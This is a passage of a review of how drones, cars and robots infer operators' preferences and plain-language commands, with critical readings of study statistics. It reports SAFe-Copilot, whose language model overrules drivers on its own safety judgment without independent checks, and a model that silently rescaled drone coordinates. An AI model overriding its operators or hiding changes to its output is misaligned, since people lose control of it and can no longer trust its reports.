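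A newer measure, in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), focuses on behaviour by comparing a person's ranking of several paths with the objective function's ranking. Like the four tests, it assesses alignment at a single point in time. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, concludes that researchers do not yet understand well how to assess alignment while a person and a machine keep influencing each other.

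### Ten rescuers and an older method

Ten public-safety experts tried RINAO on the backpacker scenario, which covered 39 square kilometres. They were 22 to 79 years old, with a median of 13.5 years' experience. All were qualified drone pilots or had taken a course in managing searches. Each learned to use the interface on a tablet, then added inputs until they were satisfied with the map, which showed higher values as larger circles.

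The comparison method was maximum-margin inverse reinforcement learning, which Abbeel and Ng published in 2004. It starts from complete paths a person has drawn and measures how much they pass near each feature. It then finds weights that make the person's paths score higher than the planner's earlier paths by the widest possible margin. The planner finds the best path for those weights, the method adds it to the comparison, and the cycle repeats until the planner's paths resemble the person's. Participants drew their paths from four launch sites. The method used the same map features and sketches as RINAO, but learned from these paths instead of the marked points.

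The researchers also asked each participant to rate 21 places from −1 (avoid) to 2 (important to visit) and compared these ratings with the software's estimates.

| Measure | RINAO | Comparison method | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freely named features (best score 1) | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.0098 |
| Features ranked from a list (best score 1) | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Person's best path (best score 1) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.065 |
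| Choices between two paths (best score 1) | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Error in rating places (best score 0) | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.02 |
| Time to infer the weights | 1.74 s | 13.97 s | Not given |

RINAO's clearest advantage is speed. An operator who changes a mark can see the result in about two seconds, which makes it practical to keep adjusting the marks and checking the map. One participant went through 17 rounds and still considered redoing the inputs.

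RINAO also needed only 1.6% as much data as the method that used drawn paths. This figure compares the number of marked points with the number of points in the paths, and excludes the sketches that both methods used. A person can draw a path with hundreds of points in one sweep of a finger, so RINAO did not necessarily save 98% of the effort. But the participants found paths hard to provide. One said, "It's hard to choose a single flight path that I would follow", because searchers adjust their route to the terrain as they go.

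The evidence that RINAO correctly inferred what mattered to the rescuers is much weaker. Both methods agreed very little with the features participants freely named. The difference between 0.18 and 0.17 has no practical importance, though it is statistically significant because the test measures how consistently one method scores higher, even if only slightly. Ray and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to participants who named few features or misunderstood the question. One participant listed footprints, which are useful to a searcher but do not appear on any map.

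Some of the disagreement came from the software. Of the features RINAO lacked, participants most often named peaks and ridges. These matter in a search for someone who may have been climbing a peak, but RINAO could not give them a weight. If a rescuer marked several points along a ridge, RINAO would have had to attribute the choice to something else, such as a lack of trees. The rescuer could have sketched the ridge, but only after realising that it was missing from the software. Ray and colleagues recommend adding elevation data.

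On choices between two paths, RINAO's choices matched the participants' 57% of the time, and the comparison method's matched 49% of the time. Neither result is impressive, because guessing would produce a match about half the time if the person and the software always picked one of the two paths. Both could also be unsure, so the exact level of chance is harder to state. The difference between the methods was not statistically significant, but ten people are too few to show that they are equally good.

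The error in rating places is RINAO's best result, but it is difficult to interpret. The formula divides each squared error by the variance of the software's estimate:

error = Σ (estimated rating − person's rating)² / variance

A mistake of one point adds 0.1 to the total if the variance is 10, but only 0.02 if it is 50. A method with a larger variance can therefore get a lower error even if its estimates are no closer to the person's ratings. Ray and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how the two methods handle uncertainty. Errors that weren't divided by the variance would have shown which method's estimates were closer.

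The order of the experiment also favoured RINAO. Participants refined their inputs while looking at RINAO's map before taking the tests, but had no similar opportunity to correct the other method's estimate. The map may even have changed their minds, since some people noticed flow lines only after seeing it. That is useful in a rescue, but it makes agreement easier to reach in a test of whether software has inferred what someone already wanted.

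### How the rescuers used the interface

The participants gave RINAO a mean score of 73 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, where 68 is about average. One said it "lets me be more of a searcher than a pilot". Their lowest score was for confidence in using the system, which is understandable because they had practiced for less than an hour, while rescue pilots normally train for dozens of hours on a new aircraft.

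They also used it very differently. One participant entered 1 phrase, 2 priorities and 6 points, while another entered 9 phrases, 10 priorities and 190 points. To keep the drone in the southern valley, some told it to go inside the southern valley, one told it not to go inside the northern valley, and another drew a no-fly area around the north. A human colleague would understand all of these as the same instruction, but RINAO gives them different features and starting weights. Two participants found it confusing to choose between them.

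The display could explain these differences further, for instance by showing the weights or their uncertainty. Ray and colleagues left out the uncertainty to limit the operator's workload. Sanneman found a similar trade-off in experiments on explaining objective functions, as more complete information tended to increase people's workload. Grouping features into broader concepts was a promising compromise, provided the concepts suited the task and the user.

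### From a map of values to a search

No aircraft flew using the inferred maps in this study. A simple planner produced the test paths by moving around the grid and collecting each cell's value once. A real search needs more than this planner, because the places a rescuer values most are not always where the missing person is.

An earlier version of the system dealt with this in simulation. Ray, Laouar and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Autonomy for UAS Target Search*, asked five rescuers to mark paper maps for a search for a missing fly-fisherman. The planner kept the rescuer's priorities separate from its own estimate of where the man was. It earned points from the rescuer's map for each new cell it visited, lost 1 point for every step, and earned 1,000 for finding him. The reward for finding him had to be higher than the value of any cell, or the drone might have kept visiting the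 places the rescuer had prioritised while ignoring signs that the man was elsewhere.

Across 400 simulated searches for each rescuer, this planner found the man before the battery ran low in 57.6% of runs. A drone that flew to the marked points, swept the sketched areas back and forth and then swept the whole map, as current automated flights do, succeeded in 39.1%. The planner's advantage ranged from 5 percentage points for one rescuer to 31 for another.

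This is better evidence of practical value than the alignment scores, but it does not isolate the benefit of inferring preferences. The new planner also accounted for uncertain sightings, unlike the back-and-forth sweep. Running the same planner without the rescuers' maps would have shown how much the maps contributed. The simulated man's location was also based on the judgement of the rescuers' own squad chief, who may well think about searches as they do.

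The Colorado group has also tested related software, called SAFARI, with a real drone. Aerospace America reports that the head of a volunteer rescue team's drone unit flew the drone from a tablet and had 40 minutes to find some cones. He also had to avoid simulated helicopter traffic, complete tasks meant to distract him from the camera, and listen to radio messages from mock ground teams for clues about where the cones were.

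## Learning a driver's preferences from steering corrections and speech

RINAO's users had time to mark a map before a mission, but a person supervising a partly automated car may have only a second or two before it reaches an obstacle. The quickest way to object is to turn the wheel, and the driver has no time to compare alternatives first. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combined steering corrections with speech so that software could use each to interpret the other.

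### What a turn of the wheel leaves open

In their example, a car nears a construction zone and the driver nudges the wheel. The software can measure how the nudge changed the car's path but can't determine the driver's reason from that alone. The driver may want to avoid construction zones, change lanes or stay close to a puddle. If the driver also says "Stay away from the cones", the reason is clear, but the instruction, like the drone operator's "keep your distance from the truck", doesn't specify how far.

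In 2017, Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues introduced a way to learn from physical corrections alone. The software extends the nudge into a complete path, compares it with the path the machine had planned, and applies the noisy-choice model with a penalty for large corrections, which take effort:

P(correction | weights) ∝ exp(weights · ΔΦ − λ × size²)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and ΔΦ is how much the correction changed each feature, such as distance from cones. The number λ expresses how much people dislike the effort. With a bell-shaped prior centred on the current weights, this leads to a simple update:

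new weight = old weight + s × ΔΦ

Here s is the variance of the prior, which determines how freely the weight can move. Somers and Hollinger's route planner used the same rule, with a learning rate in place of s. The rule's weakness is that it changes the weight of every feature the nudge affected, including features the driver was not thinking about.

### One correction with and without words

QuickLAP uses a large language model, GPT-4o in the published tests, to turn the driver's words into numbers. A first prompt asks which features the words concern, and the model returns 1 or 0 for each. A second asks how far each weight should move (μ) and how confident the model is (m, from 0 to 1). Both prompts include the effect of the steering on each feature, so the model can interpret "that thing" by checking what the driver steered away from. The update becomes:

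change in weight = (v × ΔΦ + μ) / (v / s + 1)

The first prompt sets s, which is about 1 for a selected feature and one-millionth for any other. The model's confidence sets v, the variance of the suggested shift. With the published settings:

v = (1.2 × (1 − m) / (m + 0.001))²

When confidence is high, v is close to zero and the weight moves by about μ. When confidence is low, v is large and the formula approaches the steering-only rule.

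Suppose, with invented numbers, that all the weights start at 1. The nudge raises the cone feature by 0.30 but lowers lane-keeping by 0.20 and distance from puddles by 0.10. The driver says "Stay away from the cones". The language model selects only the cones and suggests raising their weight by 4, with a confidence of 0.8. QuickLAP caps each suggested shift at five times the change made by the steering, here 5 × 0.30 = 1.5. The confidence gives v ≈ 0.09, so:

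change in cone weight = (0.09 × 0.30 + 1.5) / (0.09 / 1 + 1) ≈ 1.40

If the driver had said "Be careful" instead, the model might have selected both cones and puddles and output a shift of 0.5 for each, with a confidence of 0.2. That gives v ≈ 22.8, so the steering largely determines the result.

| Weight after the correction | Steering only | "Stay away from the cones" | "Be careful" |
|---|---|---|---|
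| Distance from cones | 1.30 | 2.40 | 1.31 |
| Lane-keeping | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Distance from puddles | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

With the clear instruction, the words determine which weight changes, and the steering limits how much. A nudge with half the effect would have halved the cap and raised the cone weight by only 0.70. QuickLAP learns only the weight, and the planner sets the missing distance by balancing that weight against lane-keeping and speed. Taken literally, the cap also means that the car would learn nothing from a remark made without touching the wheel, because the cap is five times the nudge's effect, which would be zero.

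### Four simulated roads and fifteen people

Abi Nader and colleagues first tested QuickLAP with a simulated driver whose true weights they knew. The driver made four corrections per run and used one of six phrases, from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone". One comparison method learned from steering alone. Another used the language model to select which weights could change, but not to suggest by how much. The error is the average squared difference between the learned and true weights, after scaling both sets to the same overall length.

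| Simulated road | Steering only | Steering with selected weights | QuickLAP | QuickLAP's reduction from steering only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, cone | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 70% |
| Two lanes, cone and puddle | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Three lanes, cone, puddle and car | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 23% |
| Four lanes, cone, puddle and cars | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 35% |

The paper's headline reduction in error of over 70% holds only on the two simplest roads. Averaged over all four, the error fell by 59%, from 0.51 to 0.21. One likely reason for the weaker results is that every phrase was meant to be about the cones, so repeating them could not convey that the simulated driver cared even more about other cars on the busier roads, with a weight of 50 against 40 for cones.

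The exact wording mattered little, and average errors for the six phrases ranged from 0.17 to 0.28. On the four-lane road, a version that updated the weights from the language model's suggestions alone did about as well as full QuickLAP. The simulations therefore don't show that the update needs the steering term, though the language model's prompts still included the effects of the steering.

Fifteen participants with a gaming wheel and a microphone each taught the car using steering alone, speech alone and QuickLAP in turn. People were harder to interpret because some said things like "move to the right lane", which matched none of the car's features. When that happened, QuickLAP relied more on the steering. QuickLAP learned significantly more accurately than either steering or speech alone, and participants ranked it above both.

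They also found it significantly more understandable than steering alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable. The paper reports a significant effect (p = 0.048) on how collaborative the car seemed, but the test statistic printed beside that value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08.

The experimenters showed participants the driving behaviour to teach, so the study tested how well people could convey a given preference, not whether QuickLAP could learn their own preferences. QuickLAP also has not been shown to run fast enough for real traffic. Each correction needed two calls to the language model, and a simulated episode covering about 7 seconds of driving took about a minute to run.

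### A destination and a route from the same few nudges

QuickLAP's car has a known road to follow, but if a machine does not know the destination, a nudge to the right could mean that the goal is on the right or that the person wants to pass an obstacle on that side. Peltzer, Asmar and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Human Path Preferences in Robot Navigation with Minimal Interventions*, infer the destination and the preferred path together, because software that infers only one can become confident in the wrong answer.

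Suppose a robot's goal is on the left or right of a room, with a table in the way, and the person steers right twice. Software that considers only the goal might give a right turn a probability of 0.2 if the goal is on the left and 0.8 if it is on the right. Its probability for the left goal then falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and then to 0.06. Joint inference considers every combination of goal and route:

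| Goal | Preferred side of the table | Probability of steering right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.1 |
| Left | Right | 0.8 |
| Right | Left | 0.2 |
| Right | Right | 0.9 |

If the four combinations are equally probable at first, two right turns lower the probability of the left goal only to 0.43 but raise the probability that the person wants to pass on the right to 0.97. The robot can go round the table as instructed without ruling out either destination.

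The method divides the open space into regions along the lines of the obstacles' edges. A route preference lists, for each region, the neighbouring region the person wants to enter next. A nudge updates only the inferred goal and the inferred preference for the robot's current region, so the software doesn't have to compare every possible route through the building. However, if the regions are very small, the software may treat a general wish to go right as applying only to the next step.

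Peltzer and colleagues simulated 30-step missions with noisy human input. A run succeeded if the robot reached the goal in time and moved between regions only in ways the person preferred.

| Steps between inputs | Robot follows the latest input | Robot infers the goal only | Robot infers goal and route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 28% | 55% |
| 10 | 33% | 17% | 41% |
| 30 | 17% | 16% | 30% |

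If the person steers constantly, the robot does best by simply obeying, which supports the view that machines should not guess what people can tell them. Inferring preferences helps when the person gives few inputs, though the robot still failed in 70% of runs with a single input. The researchers wrote the route preferences into the simulation by hand, so the results don't show how well the method would follow real people's preferences.

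### Complaints from the passenger seat

In *User-Driven Adaptation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) used passengers' complaints to update the weights given to travel time, attractive surroundings and road condition. A passenger can object without touching the wheel and only has to say what was wrong, such as too much noise.

The software uses a genetic algorithm, which generates many sets of weights, favours the best and makes new ones by mixing and slightly altering them. A good set should stay close to the previous weights, because preferences usually change gradually. It should also lead to a route that avoids the places the passenger complained about, and give more weight to whatever the complaint concerned.

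The complaint "too noisy", for instance, concerns the surroundings. If the weight on surroundings is 0.33 and the required increase is 0.1, a set of weights that leaves it at 0.33 gets the full penalty, one that raises it to 0.38 gets half, and one that raises it to 0.43 gets none. Returning to a place the passenger complained about carries a much larger penalty than failing to raise the weight.

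Twenty participants watched videos of simulated drives on three maps. Each map had four routes, and the system, which started with equal weights, recommended one. Complaints about its recommendations fell from 20 on the first map to 11 on the second and 2 on the third. The number of participants who ranked the recommended route first rose from 4 to 12 and then 19.

These results are encouraging, but no participant used a system that ignored complaints, so differences between the maps could explain part of the improvement. The study also compared the learned weights with participants' own statements using cosine similarity, where 1 means identical proportions. The median rose from 0.926 to 0.990. However, the equal weights used as the starting point can score high on this measure even when a person's preferences are uneven. For example, they would score 0.87 for someone who cares three times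 as much about one quality as about each of the others.

The participants' own statements were also unstable, with only 7 of the 20 giving the same preferences before and after the experiment. One initially disliked long routes but changed their mind after watching the noisy, bumpy alternatives. This participant may have discovered a preference more than changed one, but software that relied on the first statement would have been wrong in either case. The drives lasted only 40 to 80 seconds and nobody felt the bumps, so the study provides little evidence of how people would weigh comfort against a much longer journey.

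### When the driver's plan looks dangerous

A driver's correction can be a mistake, for instance because the driver is distracted. *SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets software overrule the driver. The system acts whenever the driver intervenes. In a second mode, it requests help when the car's planner produces candidate paths that differ widely or keep changing.

A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, receives three pictures of the road taken half a second apart. It also receives descriptions of the driver's steering, pedal use and attention, and of the car's own plan. It infers the driver's aim and then selects the driver's plan, the car's plan or a combination. A combination merges the plans' described goals rather than their paths, because averaging two paths can defeat the purpose of both. For example, averaging a swerve around an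 obstacle with a stop before it may send the car slowly into the obstacle.

In one scenario, the driver brakes hard and glances left as a fire engine approaches. The model infers that the driver wants to give way, and that the car's plan to continue at 20 mph could be dangerous. In another, sun glare has washed out the camera image, so the model defers to the driver.

The hardest published case involves an open car door blocking the lane. The driver steers left around it, crossing a solid yellow line as oncoming traffic approaches. The driver's aim is reasonable, but the manoeuvre could cause a head-on collision, while the cautious plan produced by the car may delay the trip. The model combines the two plans into one that it rates as safer and that still gets the car past the door. The combined plan lets the car cross the line temporarily and return to its lane once that is safe.

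The driver therefore sets the aim, but the model chooses how to achieve it based on its own assessment of safety, progress and normal driving practice, so neither the driver nor the traffic code has the final say. Separating aim from manner is sensible, and would have suited the Moscow crew who wanted to go around less steeply than their autopilot did. But the same model both proposes the compromise and assesses its safety, and Nguyen and colleagues leave verification of the resulting plans to future work. A hard constraint on the gap to oncoming cars could provide an independent check without inferring what the driver wants.

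The constraint would have to be well chosen. A comparison system with fixed rules, including a ban on crossing solid yellow lines, accepted only 53% to 60% of a simulated driver's correct plans. SAFe-Copilot accepted all of them, so its only errors were accepting bad plans. When the simulated driver was supposed to be right 25% of the time, one in five of the plans SAFe-Copilot accepted was wrong. However, the figures for that test are not quite consistent, because combined with the reported accuracy of 90%, they imply that the driver was right 40% of the time rather than 25%.

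In a survey with 38 responses, participants agreed with the system's decisions in 92% of cases and called 5.3% of its plans unacceptable. They judged scripted drivers from the same three pictures given to the model, so the results show that the decisions seemed sensible to onlookers, but not that the system can identify a real driver's aim. On 180 simulated scenarios from a standard benchmark, adding human input and SAFe-Copilot to a self-driving program reduced its collision rate from 46% to 39%. The comparison was with the program alone, so the human input may account for much of the reduction.

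### A driverless taxi asks about a school bus

A driverless taxi has no driver to correct its steering, but it can request help from a remote worker in uncertain situations. Waymo (2026), the largest US operator, describes this remote assistance as advice, not control. In February 2026, it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

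A direct question avoids most of the ambiguity of a nudge. The car can ask a yes-or-no question about one fact, so it has no weights to infer. The answer can still be wrong, as it was on 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, used video to reconstruct the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers in either direction to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

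The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved. Nobody crashed. The report is preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

Software could treat such an answer as evidence instead of as a fact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car's sensors make it 95% probable that the signals are active. Suppose also that agents answer "No" for 2% of buses with active signals and 98% of the rest. Then:

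P(active | "No") = (0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.28

A 28% chance that children are boarding is a good reason to stay put and ask a second agent. If the sensor data had indicated only a 50% probability that the signals were active, the same answer would lower that chance to 2% and the car would drive on. An accurate answer therefore matters most when the car's own evidence is weakest, which is also when the car has most reason to ask.

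Senator Markey's office questioned seven companies about remote assistance in February 2026. All of them claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the office pointed out that the Austin incident casts doubt on this.

Waymo's cars also passed school buses in 2025, but for a different reason. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US road-safety regulator, traces the fault to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Some cars stopped correctly for a bus, then drove on to clear the road because the software wrongly determined that they were blocking the bus. In November 2025, Waymo updated the software so that it no longer prioritized getting out of a vehicle's way over the requirement to remain stopped.

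That update corrected a priority, much as a hard constraint would. But a rule to wait for a bus with active signals works only if the car registers the signals as active, and in January the agent told it they were not. A separate rule could have required the car to wait whenever its own sensors detected an extended stop arm, whatever the agent said.

In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Austin had documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo replied that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*,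 2026), but citations count only the violations that led to a penalty.

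## Language models that turn a commander's words into drone tasks

A commander who radios an order to a group of drones gives the software only words, while a driver who says "Stay away from the cones" and turns the wheel also gives it steering to interpret. Earlier systems needed either a person at a control station to break the commander's order down into routes and settings, or a fixed vocabulary like RINAO's map phrases. A large language model can now do most of this translation, but its plan may not match what the commander intended.

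*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LLM-CRF, a system for rescuers who direct several drones after an earthquake, flood or fire. The operator speaks or marks an image, and the software proposes a plan for all the drones.

### One order, from speech to flight plan

In their example, an operator wants two drones to check a collapsed red-roofed building in area B for signs of life and a third to relay communications from high up. Without the system, the operator would have to look up the building's coordinates, plan two routes around obstacles, switch on the thermal cameras and choose a position for the relay.

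The table below shows how LLM-CRF processes this order, with details taken from the three drones in the paper's experiment. One drone maps the area from 50 to 100 metres up, one searches with an infrared camera at 10 to 30 metres, and one relays communications.

| Step | What the software does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Turns speech into text and adds image marks, earlier dialogue and the state of the site and drones | The order, with the buildings recognised so far |
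| Interpretation | Fills in a form with the type of task, target, priority, constraints and area | Search the red-roofed building in area B, urgently, with thermal imaging |
| Division | Splits the task until each part suits one drone | Map obstacles, search for body heat, relay communications |
| Assignment | Matches each part to a drone's role | One part for each drone |
| Sequencing | Puts the parts in order and writes the program | Mapping comes first, because the infrared drone must stay above 50 metres over unmapped ground |
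| Feedback | Shows a summary, the reasoning and the program | Operator approves or objects |

A vision model describes the drones' images, which lets the system connect "red-roofed" to a particular building. The language model's prompt includes the drones' performance, standard search tactics and worked examples, so a rescue team could change the tactics without retraining the model.

The completed form still has to be interpreted. The operator asked for two drones to look for signs of life, but only one of the three has an infrared camera. Using the second drone to map obstacles is sensible, but the operator may have wanted it to look for people with its ordinary camera.

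The drones do not start until the operator confirms the plan. If the operator objects, for instance by saying "Avoid the northwest quadrant" after a weather alert, the software treats the objection as a high-priority constraint and plans again.

### Ten operators and a comparison with programming

Ji and colleagues recruited three expert, four intermediate and three novice drone operators. Each used four methods in ten simulated disaster scenes, for 100 trials per method. The mission was always to map the disaster zone, find the survivors and maintain the communications link. A trial failed if a drone hit an obstacle, flew too far from the relay or entered a high-wind zone, which could appear after the first minute.

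In the manual method, operators wrote and debugged a Python program for the drones. The second method used the same language model as LLM-CRF, but without the background knowledge and examples. The third was LLM-CRF without operator approval, and the fourth was the full system.

| Measure | Manual programming | Language model alone | LLM-CRF without approval | Full LLM-CRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
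| Successful missions | 87% | 11% | 62% | 94% |
| Survivors found | 93.1% | 68.5% | 79.8% | 94.8% |
| Average mission time | 1,295 s | 393 s | 387 s | 463 s |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 71.2 | 68.5 | 42.8 | 28.3 |

The full system cut the average time by 64%, from about 22 minutes to 8, which shows that describing a mission is faster than programming it. However, most supervisors direct drones from a control station during a rescue instead of writing Python, and the study doesn't show that describing a mission is faster than clicking on a map.

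The difference between 94% and 87% success is also uncertain. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large roughly one time in ten if the trials were independent, but they were not, since the same ten people used every method in every scene.

Workload fell by 42.9 points, a reduction of 60%, although the paper gives it as 42.9%. The paper also contradicts itself on how approval affects workload. Its results table, the basis for the figures above, gives the full system the lower score, but its discussion swaps the two scores and describes approval as a small extra burden. If the discussion is right, workload fell by only 40% from manual programming.

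Adding background knowledge and examples to LLM-CRF's prompt made the largest difference to success, raising it from 11% to 62%. This material provides knowledge that soldiers learn in training.

Operator approval raised success from 62% to 94%. Half of the 38 failures without approval happened when a drone met a new wind zone, and an operator could help there by reporting the zone. The other half came from badly placed relays and routing errors. With approval, the system failed only six times, so operators probably caught most of those errors too. But the operators had also programmed the same mission themselves, and a rescuer who cannot read the code may miss more errors.

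Because the experimenters set the mission, the study tested planning much more than interpretation. No participant gave an order that could reasonably mean two things.

### CommandSwarm's list of permitted actions

LLM-CRF relies on a person to catch a bad plan. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) adds automatic checks to a system that directs a simulated robot swarm. The system translates a spoken or typed command into English, and a filter rejects it if it is unsafe or irrelevant. A language model then writes a behaviour tree, a structured program of actions and conditions. A "sequence" runs its steps in order, and a "fallback" tries alternatives until one works.

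Finally, a parser (a program that checks structure) rejects the tree if its format is wrong, a required part is missing, or any step is not on a list of permitted actions and conditions. The language model therefore cannot run a plan on its own.

Majeed and Majid trained a model with about 10 billion parameters on 2,063 artificial pairs of commands and trees, then tested it on 50 others. The table gives the share of trees that the parser accepted.

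| Examples in the prompt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72% |
| One | 86% | 92% |
| Two | 94% | 98% |

Even after training, the parser rejected 28% of the trees written without examples. A rejection costs time but moves no robot. An accepted tree with the wrong meaning is more dangerous. One of the test commands told the robots to wander until they detected a target, approach it, and turn red to signal success. Suppose the list of permitted actions does not include taking photographs:

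| Tree | Parser | Fits the command? |
|---|---|---|
| Find target, approach, turn red | Accepts | Yes |
| Find target, photograph it, turn red | Rejects | No |
| Find target, turn red, approach | Accepts | No, it signals success too early |

The 98% is therefore the share of trees that the software could run, and the share that did what the operator wanted could be lower. Majeed and Majid say that a tree the software accepts may still be incorrect, and they propose running the trees in simulation and scoring whether they complete the task. They did not test the safety filter separately.

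In *UAV-SwarmAgent*, Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues (2026) describe a similar error in a prototype that planned reconnaissance for up to five drones. A language model rescaled the coordinates without reporting it, which shifted every route. A list of permitted actions would not have caught this, since flying to a coordinate is allowed. The researchers moved route planning from the language model to fixed code. This prevents that error, but fixed code can't determine why the operator wants to look at a place.

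### Three plans for one bridge

Suppose a commander with four drones says "keep an eye on the bridge". At least three plans would be a legitimate response:

| What the commander wants to know | Plan | What the plan could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Who is crossing | One drone circles above and reports every vehicle | Someone approaching the supports from the river |
| Whether anyone is about to attack it | Two drones patrol the banks and the approach roads | Ordinary traffic on the bridge |
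| Whether the flood is damaging it | One drone inspects the supports every 20 minutes and searches the valley in between | Anything that happens between visits |

All three plans consist of flying, circling, filming and reporting, so a list of permitted actions would allow them all. Stating the purpose of the order narrows the choice. If the commander says, "Keep an eye on the bridge, because the convoy has to cross at noon," the first plan becomes unlikely, but the other two remain plausible because the convoy could face an attack or a weakened bridge.

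### Guessing, asking and reading back

The software can guess which plan the commander wants, ask the commander, or state its interpretation and proceed unless the commander objects. The last option resembles the way pilots repeat instructions back to air traffic controllers, with the software in the pilot's role.

The best option depends on how much a mistake costs. Suppose the software's best guess has a 60% chance of being right, and a question and answer take 20 seconds. A read-back takes 5 seconds. The commander notices 80% of wrong ones and takes another 20 seconds to correct them. If acting on a wrong plan wastes C seconds, the expected losses are:

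guess = 0.4 × C

ask = 20

read back = 5 + 0.4 × (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × C)

| Time wasted by a wrong plan | Guess | Ask | Read back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 8 s | 20 s | 13 s |
| 60 s | 24 s | 20 s | 16 s |
| 600 s | 240 s | 20 s | 59 s |

Guessing is best when the drone can quickly turn its camera elsewhere, and asking is best when a mistake leaves the bridge unwatched for ten minutes. Reading back is best in between, but only if the commander is listening. If the commander notices just half of the wrong read-backs, the figure for reading back in this middle case rises from 16 to 21 seconds, and asking becomes slightly better.

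The wording of the read-back also matters. "Watching the bridge" fits all three plans, so the commander would approve it whichever one the software had chosen. "Drone two will circle the bridge and report vehicles" specifies the drone and its task, so the commander can object if either is wrong.

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, uses a similar calculation to decide whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. Acting on an ambiguous instruction costs 5 points, an unnecessary question costs 1, and a necessary question costs nothing. If p is the probability that the instruction is clear and the only other possibility is that it is ambiguous, the robot should act when:

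5 × (1 − p) < 1 × p, so p > 5/6

If the instruction might be unsafe, the penalty is 20 points for acting on it wrongly and 2 for asking about it. The required probability then rises to 18/19, or about 95%. An operator can change the penalties without retraining the software.

CATWAY estimates the probabilities by having a language model classify the instruction ten times and score its ambiguity, feasibility and risk. In tests with three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step, CATWAY carried out none of 142 unsafe instructions. On household instructions its average penalty was 0.28 points, against 0.83 for a model that simply chose whether to act, ask or refuse. But it carried out only 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the simpler method. The tests used written instructions for household and other ground robots, so they don't show how the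 extra questions would affect a drone commander.

Questions can also fail. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, warn that a question people find hard to answer may produce a wrong or uncertain reply and lead to more questions. Much can depend on one reply, as it did when the Waymo agent answered "No" about the school bus. But not asking can also lead to failure. *Reasoning Knowledge-Gap in Drone Planning via LLM-based Active Elicitation* (2026) describes 20 real-world trials in which a drone had to fetch medicine from one of several boxes. A planner that did not ask which box the operator meant succeeded in only 35% of them.

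### The case for plain language and the risks

In January 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, 2026) and two partners opened a $100 million competition for software that turns a commander's intent into instructions for a fleet of uncrewed vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs one of the partner organisations, said people should be able to command as they already do, in plain language that conveys effects, constraints, timing and priorities. The programme was still advancing in November, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

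Some items on Donovan's list are hard to enter with buttons, such as the three ranked aims in the OPS-USERS experiment. A commander can use a sentence to give such a ranking, explain its purpose and add an exception, such as leaving one target alone.

There is also evidence that using language to command drones saves the operator planning work, though it leaves more results to check. With UAV-SwarmAgent, one sentence saying that a house might be on fire is enough to send out several drones. The drones found the incident in 244 of 255 simulated missions covering fires, collisions and oil spills. But they sent back a median of 37 images per mission, and in wildfire missions typically only 57% of those images showed the fire.

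The first objection is that an order leaves much of its context unstated, so the result can depend on how the commander phrases it. A drone controller in *Fly as Instructed* (2026) carried out 80.6% of single instructions. Given two wordings of the same instruction, it carried out both in only 38.2% of pairs. If each wording had an independent 80.6% chance of success, it would have carried out both in about 65% of pairs. The paired instructions may have been harder, but a commander can't rely on a rephrased order having the same effect.

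Speech adds its own errors. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that corrects likely mishearings, such as "drone tree" for "drone three". In tests using artificial voices with 11 accents, it identified both the action and the intended drone correctly in only 63% of noisy recordings and 70% of clean ones. The researchers had made the test harder by deliberately leaving the drone's name out of some commands and corrupting others.

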